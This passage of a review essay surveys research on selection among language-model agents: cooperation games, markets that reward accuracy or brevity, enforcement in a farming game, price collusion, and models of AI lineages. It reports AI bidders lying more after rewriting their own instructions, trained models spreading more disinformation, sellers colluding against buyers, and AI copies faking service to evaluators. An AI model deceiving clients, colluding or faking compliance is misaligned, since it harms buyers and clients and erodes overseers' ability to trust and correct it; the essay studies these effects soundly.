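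In the Coin Game, by contrast, the agents that maximised their own payoff took over from every starting mix. Two players collect coins on a grid, and each coin belongs to one player, who loses 2 points if the other takes it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that reciprocity is harder to program for this game than for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Tit for Tat takes only a few lines of code.

Deceptive agents often used feints, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. The experiment may be weak evidence about deception that works through code, because programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when agents relied mainly on the history of play and on rewriting their own programs.

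### Do the results conflict?

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the cooperation found in pairs seems to conflict with the poor outcomes that Willis and colleagues found, and leaves open whether the copying rule or the population size explains the difference. Neither is needed to explain it, because efficiency fell sharply in all three games when Willis and colleagues moved from groups of four to groups of 64 while keeping the same copying rule and a population of 512.

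GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both studies, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference either. In pairs it was the most cooperative of the four models, and with one prompt its cooperative attitude took over in 70 per cent of runs. In groups of 64, its Selfish strategies spread through most of the population in two of the three games.

The games differ in how easily players can reciprocate. In a pair, a player knows who defected and can stop helping only that partner, whereas in an anonymous group a player can punish a defector only by no longer cooperating with everyone. Matches of 1,000 rounds also leave far more time for retaliation than matches of 20. The extinction of GPT-4o mini shows that playing in pairs doesn't guarantee cooperation if another round is unlikely.

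The studies are therefore more consistent than their headline results suggest. Cooperation spreads when partners stop helping defectors for long enough, and it declines when defectors keep receiving help or have little future payoff to lose. The theory of repeated games predicts this for any kind of player. The experiments also show that strategies written by language models are often reciprocal enough to succeed in pairs, but not in large anonymous groups.

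Even the favourable results come from short contests between a few types. A Moran process without mutation stops once one attitude has taken over, so it can't show whether the winning population would later be vulnerable to indirect invasion, in which harmless variants spread by drift and then allow defectors to invade. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments show that cooperation can take over, but not how long it would last.

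### What a model does and what selection keeps

GPT-4o mini had its highest cooperation rate, 96 per cent, in the tournament that eliminated it. Even if we could measure a model's behaviour reliably, we would therefore not know which behaviour spreads under selection.

The measure can also be unreliable. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, each model against a copy of itself. The game was presented as a story about a criminal interrogation. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector got no penalty and its partner got 10. The researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

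Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which action is better. Under the replicator equation, a population of fixed strategies then follows the same path at a different speed. Under the Fermi rule, the multiplication has the same effect as changing β, unless the researchers first rescale payoffs to a fixed range, as Willis and colleagues did.

Different models often changed their behaviour in opposite directions, and the effect also depended on the prompt's language. The language comparison is imperfect because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the players to maximise a reward.

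When no penalty in the prompt was larger than 1, all five models unexpectedly cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if called cooperative. The same label, such as "Selfish", can therefore lead to different behaviour in the same game, depending only on the units.

If models keep the same strategies when the scale changes, a table of payoffs measured at one scale also works for predicting selection at another. If the change makes one model defect more and another less, their relative payoffs change, and selection may favour a different model. Han and colleagues never paired different models, so their experiment can't show how often this would happen.

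## Language-model agents selected by markets and by competition for resources

In the experiments described so far, an agent's payoff depended on how its partners played, but in a market it may depend only on what buyers pay for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built two small markets of this kind, in which agents survived only if they avoided bankruptcy.

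### Paying for accuracy or charging for length

Each market had 20 agents. They all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

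In the accuracy market, agents also paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. Its replacement got a new prompt, which Claude wrote by rewriting "with variation" the prompt of an agent picked at random from the five most profitable.

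Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about the payments. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't plan for the market. The table shows averages over ten runs and includes a neutral condition without payments.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
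| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

An agent in the accuracy market gains 100 units for a right answer and loses 400 for a wrong one, so it must be right more than 80 per cent of the time to make a profit. At the start, the average agent lost 215 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. By the end, the average agent earned 70 units a round.

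In the token market, agents break even at 100 tokens. The average agent lost 209 units a round at the start and still lost 60 at the end, so answers might have become shorter in a longer run. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and instructions to show no reasoning. Late prompts in the accuracy market contained instructions to work step by step and check calculations.

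### What the neutral runs add

Rewriting prompts may change them in a particular direction even without selection. To measure this, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random in each round of the neutral condition and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting tended to make the agents more thorough.

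The neutral runs are therefore a better baseline than the first round. Accuracy in the accuracy market rose 57 percentage points from the first round but ended only 27 points above the neutral runs. In the token market, accuracy fell only 27 points from the first round but ended 57 points below the neutral runs. Selection in the token market probably counteracted a tendency for rewriting to improve accuracy.

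The baseline is less exact for the accuracy market, where an average of only 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round. Its prompts went through fewer rewrites than those in the neutral runs, so rewriting may have contributed less to the rise. Agents in the accuracy market also wrote longer answers than those in the neutral runs, but this difference could be due to chance.

The agents' ancestry is further evidence of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, although almost the same number of agents were replaced in both conditions.

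### Why accuracy fell when nobody charged for it

Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which change together under selection because they share a cause. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, which takes more tokens. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. It was nearly as strong in the neutral runs, so selection didn't create the link.

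The replicator equation shows how selection on one trait changes another. Let zᵢ be the accuracy of agents with prompt i, and z̄ the average accuracy of the population. If each prompt's accuracy is fixed, z̄ changes only because the shares of the prompts change:

dz̄/dt = Σ zᵢxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The right-hand side is the covariance between accuracy and payoff, which is positive if more accurate agents tend to earn more. In the token market, an agent's payoff is 100 minus the number of tokens it uses. More accurate agents use more tokens and earn less, so average accuracy falls.

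Suppose half the agents write out their working, use 400 tokens and are right 90 per cent of the time. The other half answer at once, use 100 tokens and are right 10 per cent of the time. In the token market, the careful agents lose 300 a round and the quick ones break even. In the accuracy market, the careful agents earn 50 and the quick ones lose 350. How buyers pay therefore determines which type spreads.

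Neither market is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do. Agents compete only for places in the population. As quick agents take over the token market in this example, the mean payoff rises from −150 to 0, and no agent would earn more if all of them wrote out their working. Quick agents harm anyone who needs correct answers, but no agent's payoff includes that harm. Selection can therefore produce a population that is efficient for its members but harmful to others.

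A buyer could both charge for tokens and fine errors. With a fine of F, the careful agents in the example would earn −300 − 0.1F and the quick ones −0.9F, so the careful agents would do better if F exceeded 375. A smaller fine would still favour quick, mostly wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test this combination. They expect poor performers to do worse where buyers check the work, but note that buyers sometimes can't or don't.

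The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers chose the task because they already knew that length and accuracy go together on it. The experiment shows that a market can change a trait it doesn't price, but not how often this happens. In other tasks, the affected trait may be harder to predict.

### Farms that share their output with humans

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never interacted with one another, so they couldn't penalise other agents for giving bad answers. In Chassang's farming game, agents depend on trade with each other and can refuse to trade with those that give nothing to humans.

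In each round, the agent on every farm chooses a seed to plant, and a barley farm then meets a random hops farm. Their agents read each other's constitutions and make beer only if both agree to trade. Agents win new farms in proportion to the beer they invest in expansion instead of giving to humans, and each new farm inherits its owner's constitution.

Suppose each trade gives both partners 1 unit of beer and givers send half of theirs to humans. If everyone trades with everyone, a giver invests 0.5 units per trade and a selfish agent invests 1. Selfish agents therefore spread twice as fast as givers, whatever the mix. In the donation game, givers benefit from meeting other givers more often. That wouldn't help them here, because their beer goes to humans and not to a trading partner.

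### How a chain of rules unravels

Now suppose that most givers are enforcers, who refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't give, and the rest are simple altruists, who trade with anyone. A lone selfish agent among enforcers finds no partner and disappears. But while everyone gives, simple altruists do just as well as enforcers, so they can become common by drift.

If a share y of the population are simple altruists, a rare selfish agent can trade only with them, so it invests y on average. The givers invest 0.5, so selfish agents spread once simple altruists make up more than half the population.

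This resembles the indirect invasion of Tit for Tat, where unconditional cooperators made it possible for defectors to invade. In the ten-round game, Tit for Tat lost less to a defector than an unconditional cooperator did, so occasional defectors helped protect cooperation. But here an enforcer who meets a selfish agent makes no beer, while a simple altruist trades and invests 0.5. Every selfish mutant therefore gives simple altruists an advantage over enforcers, even if the mutant soon disappears.

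Enforcement is thus a kind of cooperation. All givers benefit when others exclude selfish agents, but each giver does better by trading with the selfish agents. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a second-order dilemma in a public goods game where language-model agents can pay to sanction each other.

Adding a rule against simple altruists creates the same problem for the new rule, and Chassang proves that this holds for a chain of rules of any finite length. A mutant that lacks only the last rule can trade with everyone who traded with the original type, because nobody checks for that rule. The mutant accepts at least as many partners as the original and gives no more to humans, so its numbers never fall relative to the original's. The population therefore can't return to its former state, which Chassang's definition of stability requires it to do. The proof doesn't show how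 quickly the rules would be lost.

Strict enforcers refuse to trade with anyone who lacks any of their rules, so a mutant can't drop even the last rule without being refused. If mutants make up a share ε of the population, they can trade only with each other and invest at most ε on average. Strict enforcers invest (1 − ε)/2, which is more as long as ε is below one third. Mutants below that share therefore can't invade, whichever rule they have dropped.

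The stability comes from excluding anyone different. A population that excluded them but gave nothing would also be stable, and it would resist larger invasions because its members would keep all their beer for expansion.

### Why strict enforcement fails under repeated mutation

Once selfish agents make up a third of the population, they expand faster than strict enforcers, so it takes fewer mutants to end giving than to restore it.

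In a population of ten farms where enforcers give half their beer, a single selfish mutant among strict enforcers takes over with a probability of about 1 in 38, according to Chassang's formulas. A single strict enforcer among selfish agents takes over with a probability of 1 in 19,683. Both probabilities are below the 1 in 10 expected without selection, so each population resists the other type, but the selfish population resists far more strongly. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 512, which is also the ratio given earlier for the time spent in each state, assuming mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions.

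The assumption of equal mutation rates is optimistic because, as Chassang points out, there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle about humans than to rediscover it.

His pragmatic enforcers avoid the disadvantage of giving while they are a minority. In one version, they trade with anyone and give nothing while they make up less than half the population. Once they make up half, they trade only with each other. They start giving at 85 per cent of the population and gradually give more, up to half their beer at 95 per cent. The table shows how much each type invests on average when the rest of the population is selfish.

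| Share of enforcers | Strict enforcer | Selfish agent among strict enforcers | Pragmatic enforcer | Selfish agent among pragmatic enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.05 |

Pragmatic enforcers never invest less than selfish agents. The two types behave identically below one half, where only chance determines which becomes more common, but pragmatic enforcers expand faster above it. For ten farms and these thresholds, Chassang's formulas imply that everyone is a pragmatic enforcer about 99 per cent of the time, well above the half that his general result guarantees.

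The drawback of this stability is that humans receive nothing while pragmatic enforcers make up less than 85 per cent of the population. The agents also need to know how common their own type is. In the simulations with language models, they used humans' average share of beer in the previous round as a proxy.

### What the simulated farms did

In each round of Chassang's simulations, 40 of the 100 farms changed hands. The table shows the shares given to humans and the successful trades under each constitution, averaged over ten runs.

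| Initial constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|
| Simple altruist | 14% | 99% |
| Enforcer with one rule | 22% | 92% |
| Strict enforcer | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33% | 77% |

Harvests were nearly the same in all four cases, so farms' lower beer production under enforcement came from refusing more trades. Pragmatic enforcers lost about as many trades as strict ones but gave humans roughly a quarter more beer. The evidence for this advantage is moderate, since a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

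Giving declined in all four versions, and in the first three it averaged about 6 per cent over the last 20 rounds. Pragmatic enforcers gave a larger share than the others throughout, though their share also fell. The commitments to humans usually weakened gradually or became conditional, and many late constitutions still mentioned humans. Agents continued to refuse many trades even after they had mostly stopped giving, so enforcement was still preventing trades after much of its benefit had gone.

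Selection was only one cause of the decline. After each round, the language model revised every constitution using that farm's recent results. Before each revision, it had a one-in-four chance of replacing one principle with a new one based only on those results. A constitution could hold at most ten principles, so lessons about which seeds grew best could displace commitments to humans. A control in which farms changed hands at random, like Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral runs, would show how much giving declines through revision alone.

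Chassang repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The shares given to humans were similar, at 17, 25, 27 and 34 per cent in the same order. Enforcement reduced trade much less, because even the simple altruists completed only 86 per cent of their trades, compared with 84 per cent for strict enforcers. In single runs with gpt-5-mini, pragmatic enforcers again gave the most, but under one of two revision procedures strict enforcers gave less than agents with one rule. The advantage of the pragmatic version is therefore more consistent than the benefit of adding stricter rules.

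These agents could rely on written rules about whom to exclude. Language models may be worse at enforcement when they must decide for themselves whom to penalise. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents playing a public goods game could pay to punish others after seeing their contributions. The option to punish didn't increase cooperation at any model size tested, although it sustains cooperation among people. A program converted the agents' free-text answers into numbers, so conversion errors may have affected the result.

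### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Competition can also change an agent's behaviour without replacing the agent. This is adaptation rather than selection, though successful changes could later spread if other agents copied them. Chassang's simulation combines adaptation and selection, while Pilgrim and colleagues' markets involve only selection.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied adaptation in 50 simulated contests for contracts. Two language-model agents bid for each job, and a third model, acting as the client, chooses between them using only what they say. The bidders' true abilities are private. In one contest, neither bidder can honestly promise everything the client wants, which is a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One can meet the budget but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but costs at least $6,500.

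After a five-round session, a bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions once. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models tested won between 2 and 10 per cent of contracts before the rewrite and between 20 and 48 per cent afterwards. The share of their messages that contained a false claim rose from between 36 and 64 per cent to between 48 and 78 per cent. GPT-5's share of contracts rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and its share of messages containing a false claim rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

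It is unclear how much of this success came from deception. Before the rewrite, the models already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, yet they rarely won. The rewrite may also have made their bids more persuasive in other ways. Their low initial win rates are puzzling, because the client was instructed to choose one of the two bidders.

In a smaller test with ten contests, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after a rewrite that told it not to lie, though about 40 per cent of its messages still contained false claims. Strategies from rewrites that encouraged deception worked better in new contests. Two of the three models tested won all nine with such strategies, while Qwen won only 67 per cent with the strategy it had developed under advice to be honest.

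Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), but their experiment doesn't test this. If a client always picks one of two bidders, and all bidders use the same strategy, each wins on average half the contracts it bids for. Deception is then an ESS if every rare alternative wins less than half its contests against deceptive bidders. Testing this would require introducing rare honest bidders into a deceptive population, but in the experiment one bidder revised its instructions once.

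By the same calculation, bidders would still win half the contracts on average if deception did spread. Clients would lose, because they would pay for work that the winner couldn't deliver as promised.

### Models trained on what audiences choose

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the models themselves instead of their instructions. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product advertisements, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

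This process selects among messages, but no model replaces another, so this is again a single agent adapting. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in advertisements | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
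| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 29 per cent. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, the largest of which is 188.6 per cent for Qwen's disinformation on social media. In absolute terms, that is about three more messages in every hundred.

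The competitive gains were also small. The trained Qwen beat its untrained version in 57.5 per cent of comparisons on social media and 53 per cent in elections, but only 50.5 per cent in sales. Its advertisements still became less accurate, so training can increase misrepresentation without much benefit to the seller. The trained Llama won 55.9 per cent of its sales comparisons, and real people preferred its advertisements in 520 of 925 comparisons, nearly the same rate.

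When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation and populism rose again. Disinformation in election messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The increases in misrepresentation and populism are therefore better supported than the other effects.

El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals and the two training methods with each other, but both methods used the audience's choices. Further training might make a model less truthful even if those choices had no influence. Training another copy on randomly picked messages would show how much of the change is due to the audience's choices.

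## Why cooperation among agents need not be good for people

How often agents cooperate, how much they earn and how people outside the game fare need not change together. In the plain donation game, cooperation and average earnings always rise together, because each act of helping adds b − c to the total. They can move in opposite directions when someone gives up earnings to enforce cooperation. People outside the game, such as a seller's customers or the humans who receive beer in Chassang's farming game, may gain or lose when agents cooperate.

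### Cooperation that costs more than it brings

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, let players of a donation game punish or reward their partners. Helping gives the partner 2 and takes 1 from the helper. A punisher helps, then pays 1 to lower a defector's payoff by an amount δ. A rewarder also helps, then pays 1 to raise a cooperative partner's payoff by δ. With δ = 3, the two members of a pair earn these totals:

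| Pair | Ordinary helpers | Punishers | Rewarders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who help | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| One who helps and a defector | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Two defectors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If half the population are ordinary helpers and the rest defect, the mean payoff is 0.5. If 80 per cent are punishers and the rest defect, cooperation is far more common, but the mean payoff is only 0.16. The mean passes 0.5 only when punishers make up more than 89 per cent of the population. Once no defectors are left, punishment no longer lowers anyone's payoff, and the mean is 1. With only 60 per cent rewarders, the mean is 1.32.

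Rewarding is hard to sustain because it is itself a donation game. A player who helps but never rewards earns 1 more than a rewarder in every encounter with a cooperative partner. Such players can displace rewarders, and defectors can then invade. By contrast, helpers who don't punish have an advantage over punishers only while there are defectors to punish.

Han, Duong and Perc calculated the long-run results for a population of 50 with continuing mutation and values of δ up to 5. Punishment led to more cooperation than reward in most cases, but reward led to a higher total payoff. More powerful punishment usually lowered the total payoff.

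Some of this is arithmetic. When selection is very weak, helpers, defectors and punishers each make up about a third of the population, so about two thirds cooperate whatever δ is. The mean payoff is then about (5 − δ)/9, so harsher punishment lowers it without changing behaviour. The comparison also favours reward by assumption, since a reward that takes 1 unit from the giver and adds 3 to the recipient creates 2 units of payoff. At δ = 1, a reward would only move payoff from one player to another.

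An outside institution can fund the incentives instead. Han, Duong and Perc found that institutional reward and punishment produce the same level of cooperation if they are equally cost-effective. If 70 per cent of what the institution spends reaches the cooperators, giving a cooperator a reward of θ wastes 0.43θ. Each cooperator's help adds 1 to the total, so with a reward of 2 the net gain is only 0.14 per player even if everyone cooperates. Welfare was highest at a reward of about 1.2, when only about half the population cooperated. When each unit spent on punishment took 3 from a defector, welfare was highest at a penalty of about 1.6, when about 80 per cent cooperated.

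Two later papers look for the incentive that maximises welfare, defined as the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) also simulates players who interact only with neighbours on a grid. It reports a large gap between the incentive that maximises welfare and the one that secures cooperation with the least spending.

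*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, derives formulas for populations without such a grid. If a reward costs the institution exactly what the cooperator gains, the formulas give a single best reward size, beyond which welfare falls. If the cooperator gains more than the institution spends and selection is strong, welfare can rise, fall and rise again as the reward grows.

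Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 paper finds a single best reward size because of how it measures welfare. A reward that gives the recipient as much as it takes from the provider is a transfer, so a population in which everyone cooperates earns b − c per player however large the reward is. Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare only over the mixed populations that occur before everyone cooperates or everyone defects. A reward that roughly cancels the cooperators' disadvantage slows this transition, which raises the sum. Han, Duong and Perc used a long-run average, which doesn't have this problem.

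### When cooperation between sellers harms buyers

*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models firms that sell the same product and copy the output of whichever firm made the most profit. If firms only rarely try a different output at random, they spend almost all their time at the competitive outcome, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

Suppose, for example, that two firms sell in the same market, and that each unit costs 2 to make and sells for 14 minus the total number of units. The buyers' gain is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

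| Units made by each firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 72 |

The firms do best if each makes 3 units. If one of them tries 4, it earns 20 and its rival 15, so the rival copies it. Two firms that maximise their own profit would stop at 4 units each, but here, if one tries 5, its profit falls from 16 to 15 while its rival's falls to 12, so the rival copies it. The same happens when one tries 6. Once both make 6, a firm that tries 7 loses 7 while its rival loses 6, and a firm that goes back to 5 earns 5 while its rival earns 6, so neither change spreads.

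As in the small populations discussed earlier, a strategy can spread by harming a competitor more than it harms itself. The outcome is Pareto inefficient for the firms, but buyers gain four times as much as they did when each firm made 3 units.

Pricing algorithms can collude at buyers' expense. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that programs that learn prices by trial and error can keep prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Sara Fish and colleagues later found high prices among sellers run by large language models. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) explain that the trial-and-error programs learn to threaten retaliation against sellers who undercut them, and that prompts can steer language models towards collusion. They also cite studies linking pricing algorithms to higher prices in real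 markets.

The results are opposite because the sellers respond to different things. Vega-Redondo's firms copy whichever firm earns the most, so undercutting a rival succeeds even when it lowers both firms' profits. The pricing programs learn from their own profits over many rounds and can react to a rival's price, so they are playing a repeated game, in which retaliation can sustain cooperation as it does for Tit for Tat. This cooperation raises the sellers' profits by making customers pay higher prices.

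### One human among the pricing agents

Collina and colleagues ask whether such high prices persist when some sellers set their prices by hand. In their model, N sellers repeatedly choose a price between 0 and 1, production costs nothing, and the cheapest seller gets the sale. The AI sellers' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game. The human seller uses a "no-regret" strategy, which earns on average almost as much as the best fixed price would have.

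Suppose that all AI sellers charge 1 until a seller undercuts them, and 1/N from then on. While they cooperate, each earns 1/N per round on average. A seller can't earn more than that after undercutting, so the threat of lower prices gives sellers a reason not to undercut. A human seller who learns from experience undercuts anyway, and the price falls to about 1/N.

The price may stay somewhat higher with other threats, but Collina and colleagues prove that it averages at most about (1 + ln N)/N if a seller whose profit is no higher than the median switches to a no-regret strategy. That limit is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. When several sellers switch, the limit depends on how many do, and it is 0.09 when five switch.

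In a large market, a typical seller earns only a small part of the total profit. Because the AI strategies are in equilibrium, that seller can't earn much more by switching to a no-regret strategy. A no-regret strategy earns almost as much as any fixed price would, so the seller couldn't earn much at any fixed price either. Its rivals' prices must therefore be low most of the time.

Buyers lose this protection if the AI sellers recognise which competitors are human and adapt. Prices can then stay high however many sellers there are. They can also stay high when there are only two sellers. Real people may not follow a no-regret strategy, so experiments are a useful check. Collina and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which wider use of AI agents led to higher prices, and a third in which prices in mixed markets sometimes fell below those in all-human markets.

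### Machines that produce more machines

Buyers and sellers can both lose if the agents use production to spread themselves. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies an economy in which profit-maximising firms use AI partly to produce and promote more AI. According to the survey *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), machines in this model can make either consumer goods for humans or copies of themselves.

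A machine that makes more copies can spread even if people receive less from it. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary machines spend 50 per cent of their time making copies and a mutant spends 60 per cent. The mutant leaves 1.2 times as many copies each round, so after ten rounds it has about six times as many descendants as an ordinary machine.

Competition between firms could prevent this if firms rejected such machines, but AI systems would have to be perfectly transparent, presumably because a firm must be able to see what a machine is doing before it can refuse to use it. According to the paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), without perfect transparency, self-promoting machines destabilise every efficient allocation, and consumption falls to catastrophic levels in the only stable equilibrium. This result concerns an equilibrium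 of a theoretical economy. It doesn't show how quickly a real economy would approach that state or how much a small lack of transparency would matter along the way.

### AI systems that need human help

Selection can favour behaviour that benefits humans if humans help the systems that behave this way. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model lineages of AI systems, each made up of copies that share the same technology. Each copy either uses all its resources to replicate or uses a fraction c of them to provide a service to humans. In a fraction p of generations, a failure hits all copies at once, and they need repair to survive.

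Suppose that humans repair only copies that have served them, and that AI systems can't repair themselves. If a share f of a lineage serves humans, its size is multiplied by m(1 − cf) in a normal generation and by hf after a failure, where m and h are constants. Growth compounds over generations, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run maximises

p log(hf) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

The maximum is at f = p/c, or at 1 if p is larger than c. If failures occur in 5 per cent of generations and the service uses 10 per cent of resources, selection favours lineages in which half the copies serve humans. A lineage with no such copies grows faster in normal generations but dies out at the first failure.

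This share falls if humans sometimes repair the wrong copies or if AI systems can repair themselves. Let s be the probability that humans repair a copy that has served them, and 1 − s the probability that they repair one that hasn't. The failure rate and cost in the table are unchanged.

| Humans' accuracy, s | AI's own repair capacity, relative to humans' | Share of copies that serve humans |
|---|---|---|
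| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 75% | 0 | 2.5% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 2.5% |

Useful behaviour therefore persists only if humans direct their help accurately and AI systems continue to need that help. Humans can also reward useful copies in normal generations. If the reward is a fraction B of a copy's normal resources, all copies serve humans when (2s − 1)B is at least c. Lo and Zhao compare this condition with Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in the role of relatedness. A benefit that reaches all lineages equally, such as a larger human population that repairs every copy, gives useful lineages no advantage.

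Selection can undermine both conditions. Lineages may devote resources to repairing themselves, and a growing AI population may leave less human help for each copy. Careful evaluation is a public good, because identifying useful systems takes effort and people who don't make that effort share the benefits. In the model, humans inherit their tendency to evaluate, and selection eliminates it if everyone benefits equally. Real institutions could change much faster than an inherited tendency, for example by paying evaluators.

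Even when some copies continue to serve humans, there may be too few of them. Lo and Zhao assume that useful copies raise human population growth, that the others lower it, and that both effects increase with the ratio of AI to humans. In one simulation, selection favoured a population in which 20 per cent of copies were useful, but humans needed 32 per cent to keep growing indefinitely. The human population declined until it could no longer repair the AI systems. The AI population then collapsed, and the human population recovered.

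This protection disappears if AI systems can repair themselves well enough to outgrow humans unaided. Another 1,000 simulations started from identical conditions and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of them, the useful share reached the required level within ten human generations.

Humans could also limit the replication of systems that don't serve them, but Lo and Zhao show that too large a penalty can backfire when evaluators make mistakes. In their example, serving humans reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent, faking service reduces it by 15 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one copy in ten. Real service spreads if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent of growth. If the penalty is smaller, copies do better by not serving humans and accepting it. If it is larger, copies that really serve humans lose so much growth through mistaken penalties that faking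 does better.

The model depends on copies in the same lineage acting independently, so that some serve humans while others don't. If all copies act alike in each generation, mixing the two behaviours doesn't protect them, and selection generally favours one behaviour or the other. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts because the parameters are hard to estimate.

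### Selection for what evaluators reward

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider agents that sometimes have to choose between completing a task and following a rule. For instance, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a document that could be confidential. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that chose it reproduce.

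If the environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent, the fastest-growing lineage has 80 per cent of its copies complete the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. Each copy then makes the rewarded choice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if it always completed the task. But a lineage whose copies all complete the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule.

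Selection in this model therefore preserves good conduct to the extent that the environment rewards it, but it also preserves bad conduct that evaluators reward by mistake. If sending a document is always wrong but evaluators reward it in a tenth of generations, the fastest-growing lineage sends it a tenth of the time. In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, selection favours agents that always complete the task.

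The result also requires one judgement to decide the fate of all copies. If each customer judged their own copy and 80 per cent rewarded completing the task, a lineage would grow fastest by always completing it. Rule-following would then disappear, although a fifth of customers wanted it. When customers judge copies separately, useful conduct survives selection only if they reward it more often than the alternative.

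Brennan and colleagues also study agents that learn from experience how often each action is rewarded in each situation. With enough experience among humans, these agents come to match what humans reward. Later training that rewards only completed tasks gradually undoes this, more slowly if the agent has had more experience with humans and faster if it forgets old experience. An agent can't unlearn a built-in prohibition this way, which is an advantage when a single violation would end the deployment. But if the prohibition is mistaken, experience can't correct it.

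## Whether such selection acts on deployed AI systems

In the simulations described so far, researchers chose what to copy and what counted as success. Nobody sets such rules for all the AI systems that companies sell and people use. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin named three conditions that together produce natural selection, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied them to AI:

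- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Heredity: new individuals resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
- Differential copying: some variants leave more copies than others.

These conditions require heredity, but not genes or exact copying. Hendrycks notes that even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones if its developers reuse the earlier models' data, design and training methods. What counts as an individual depends on what people or programs copy.

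| Unit | How units differ | How new ones come to resemble old ones | Why some spread more than others |
|---|---|---|---|
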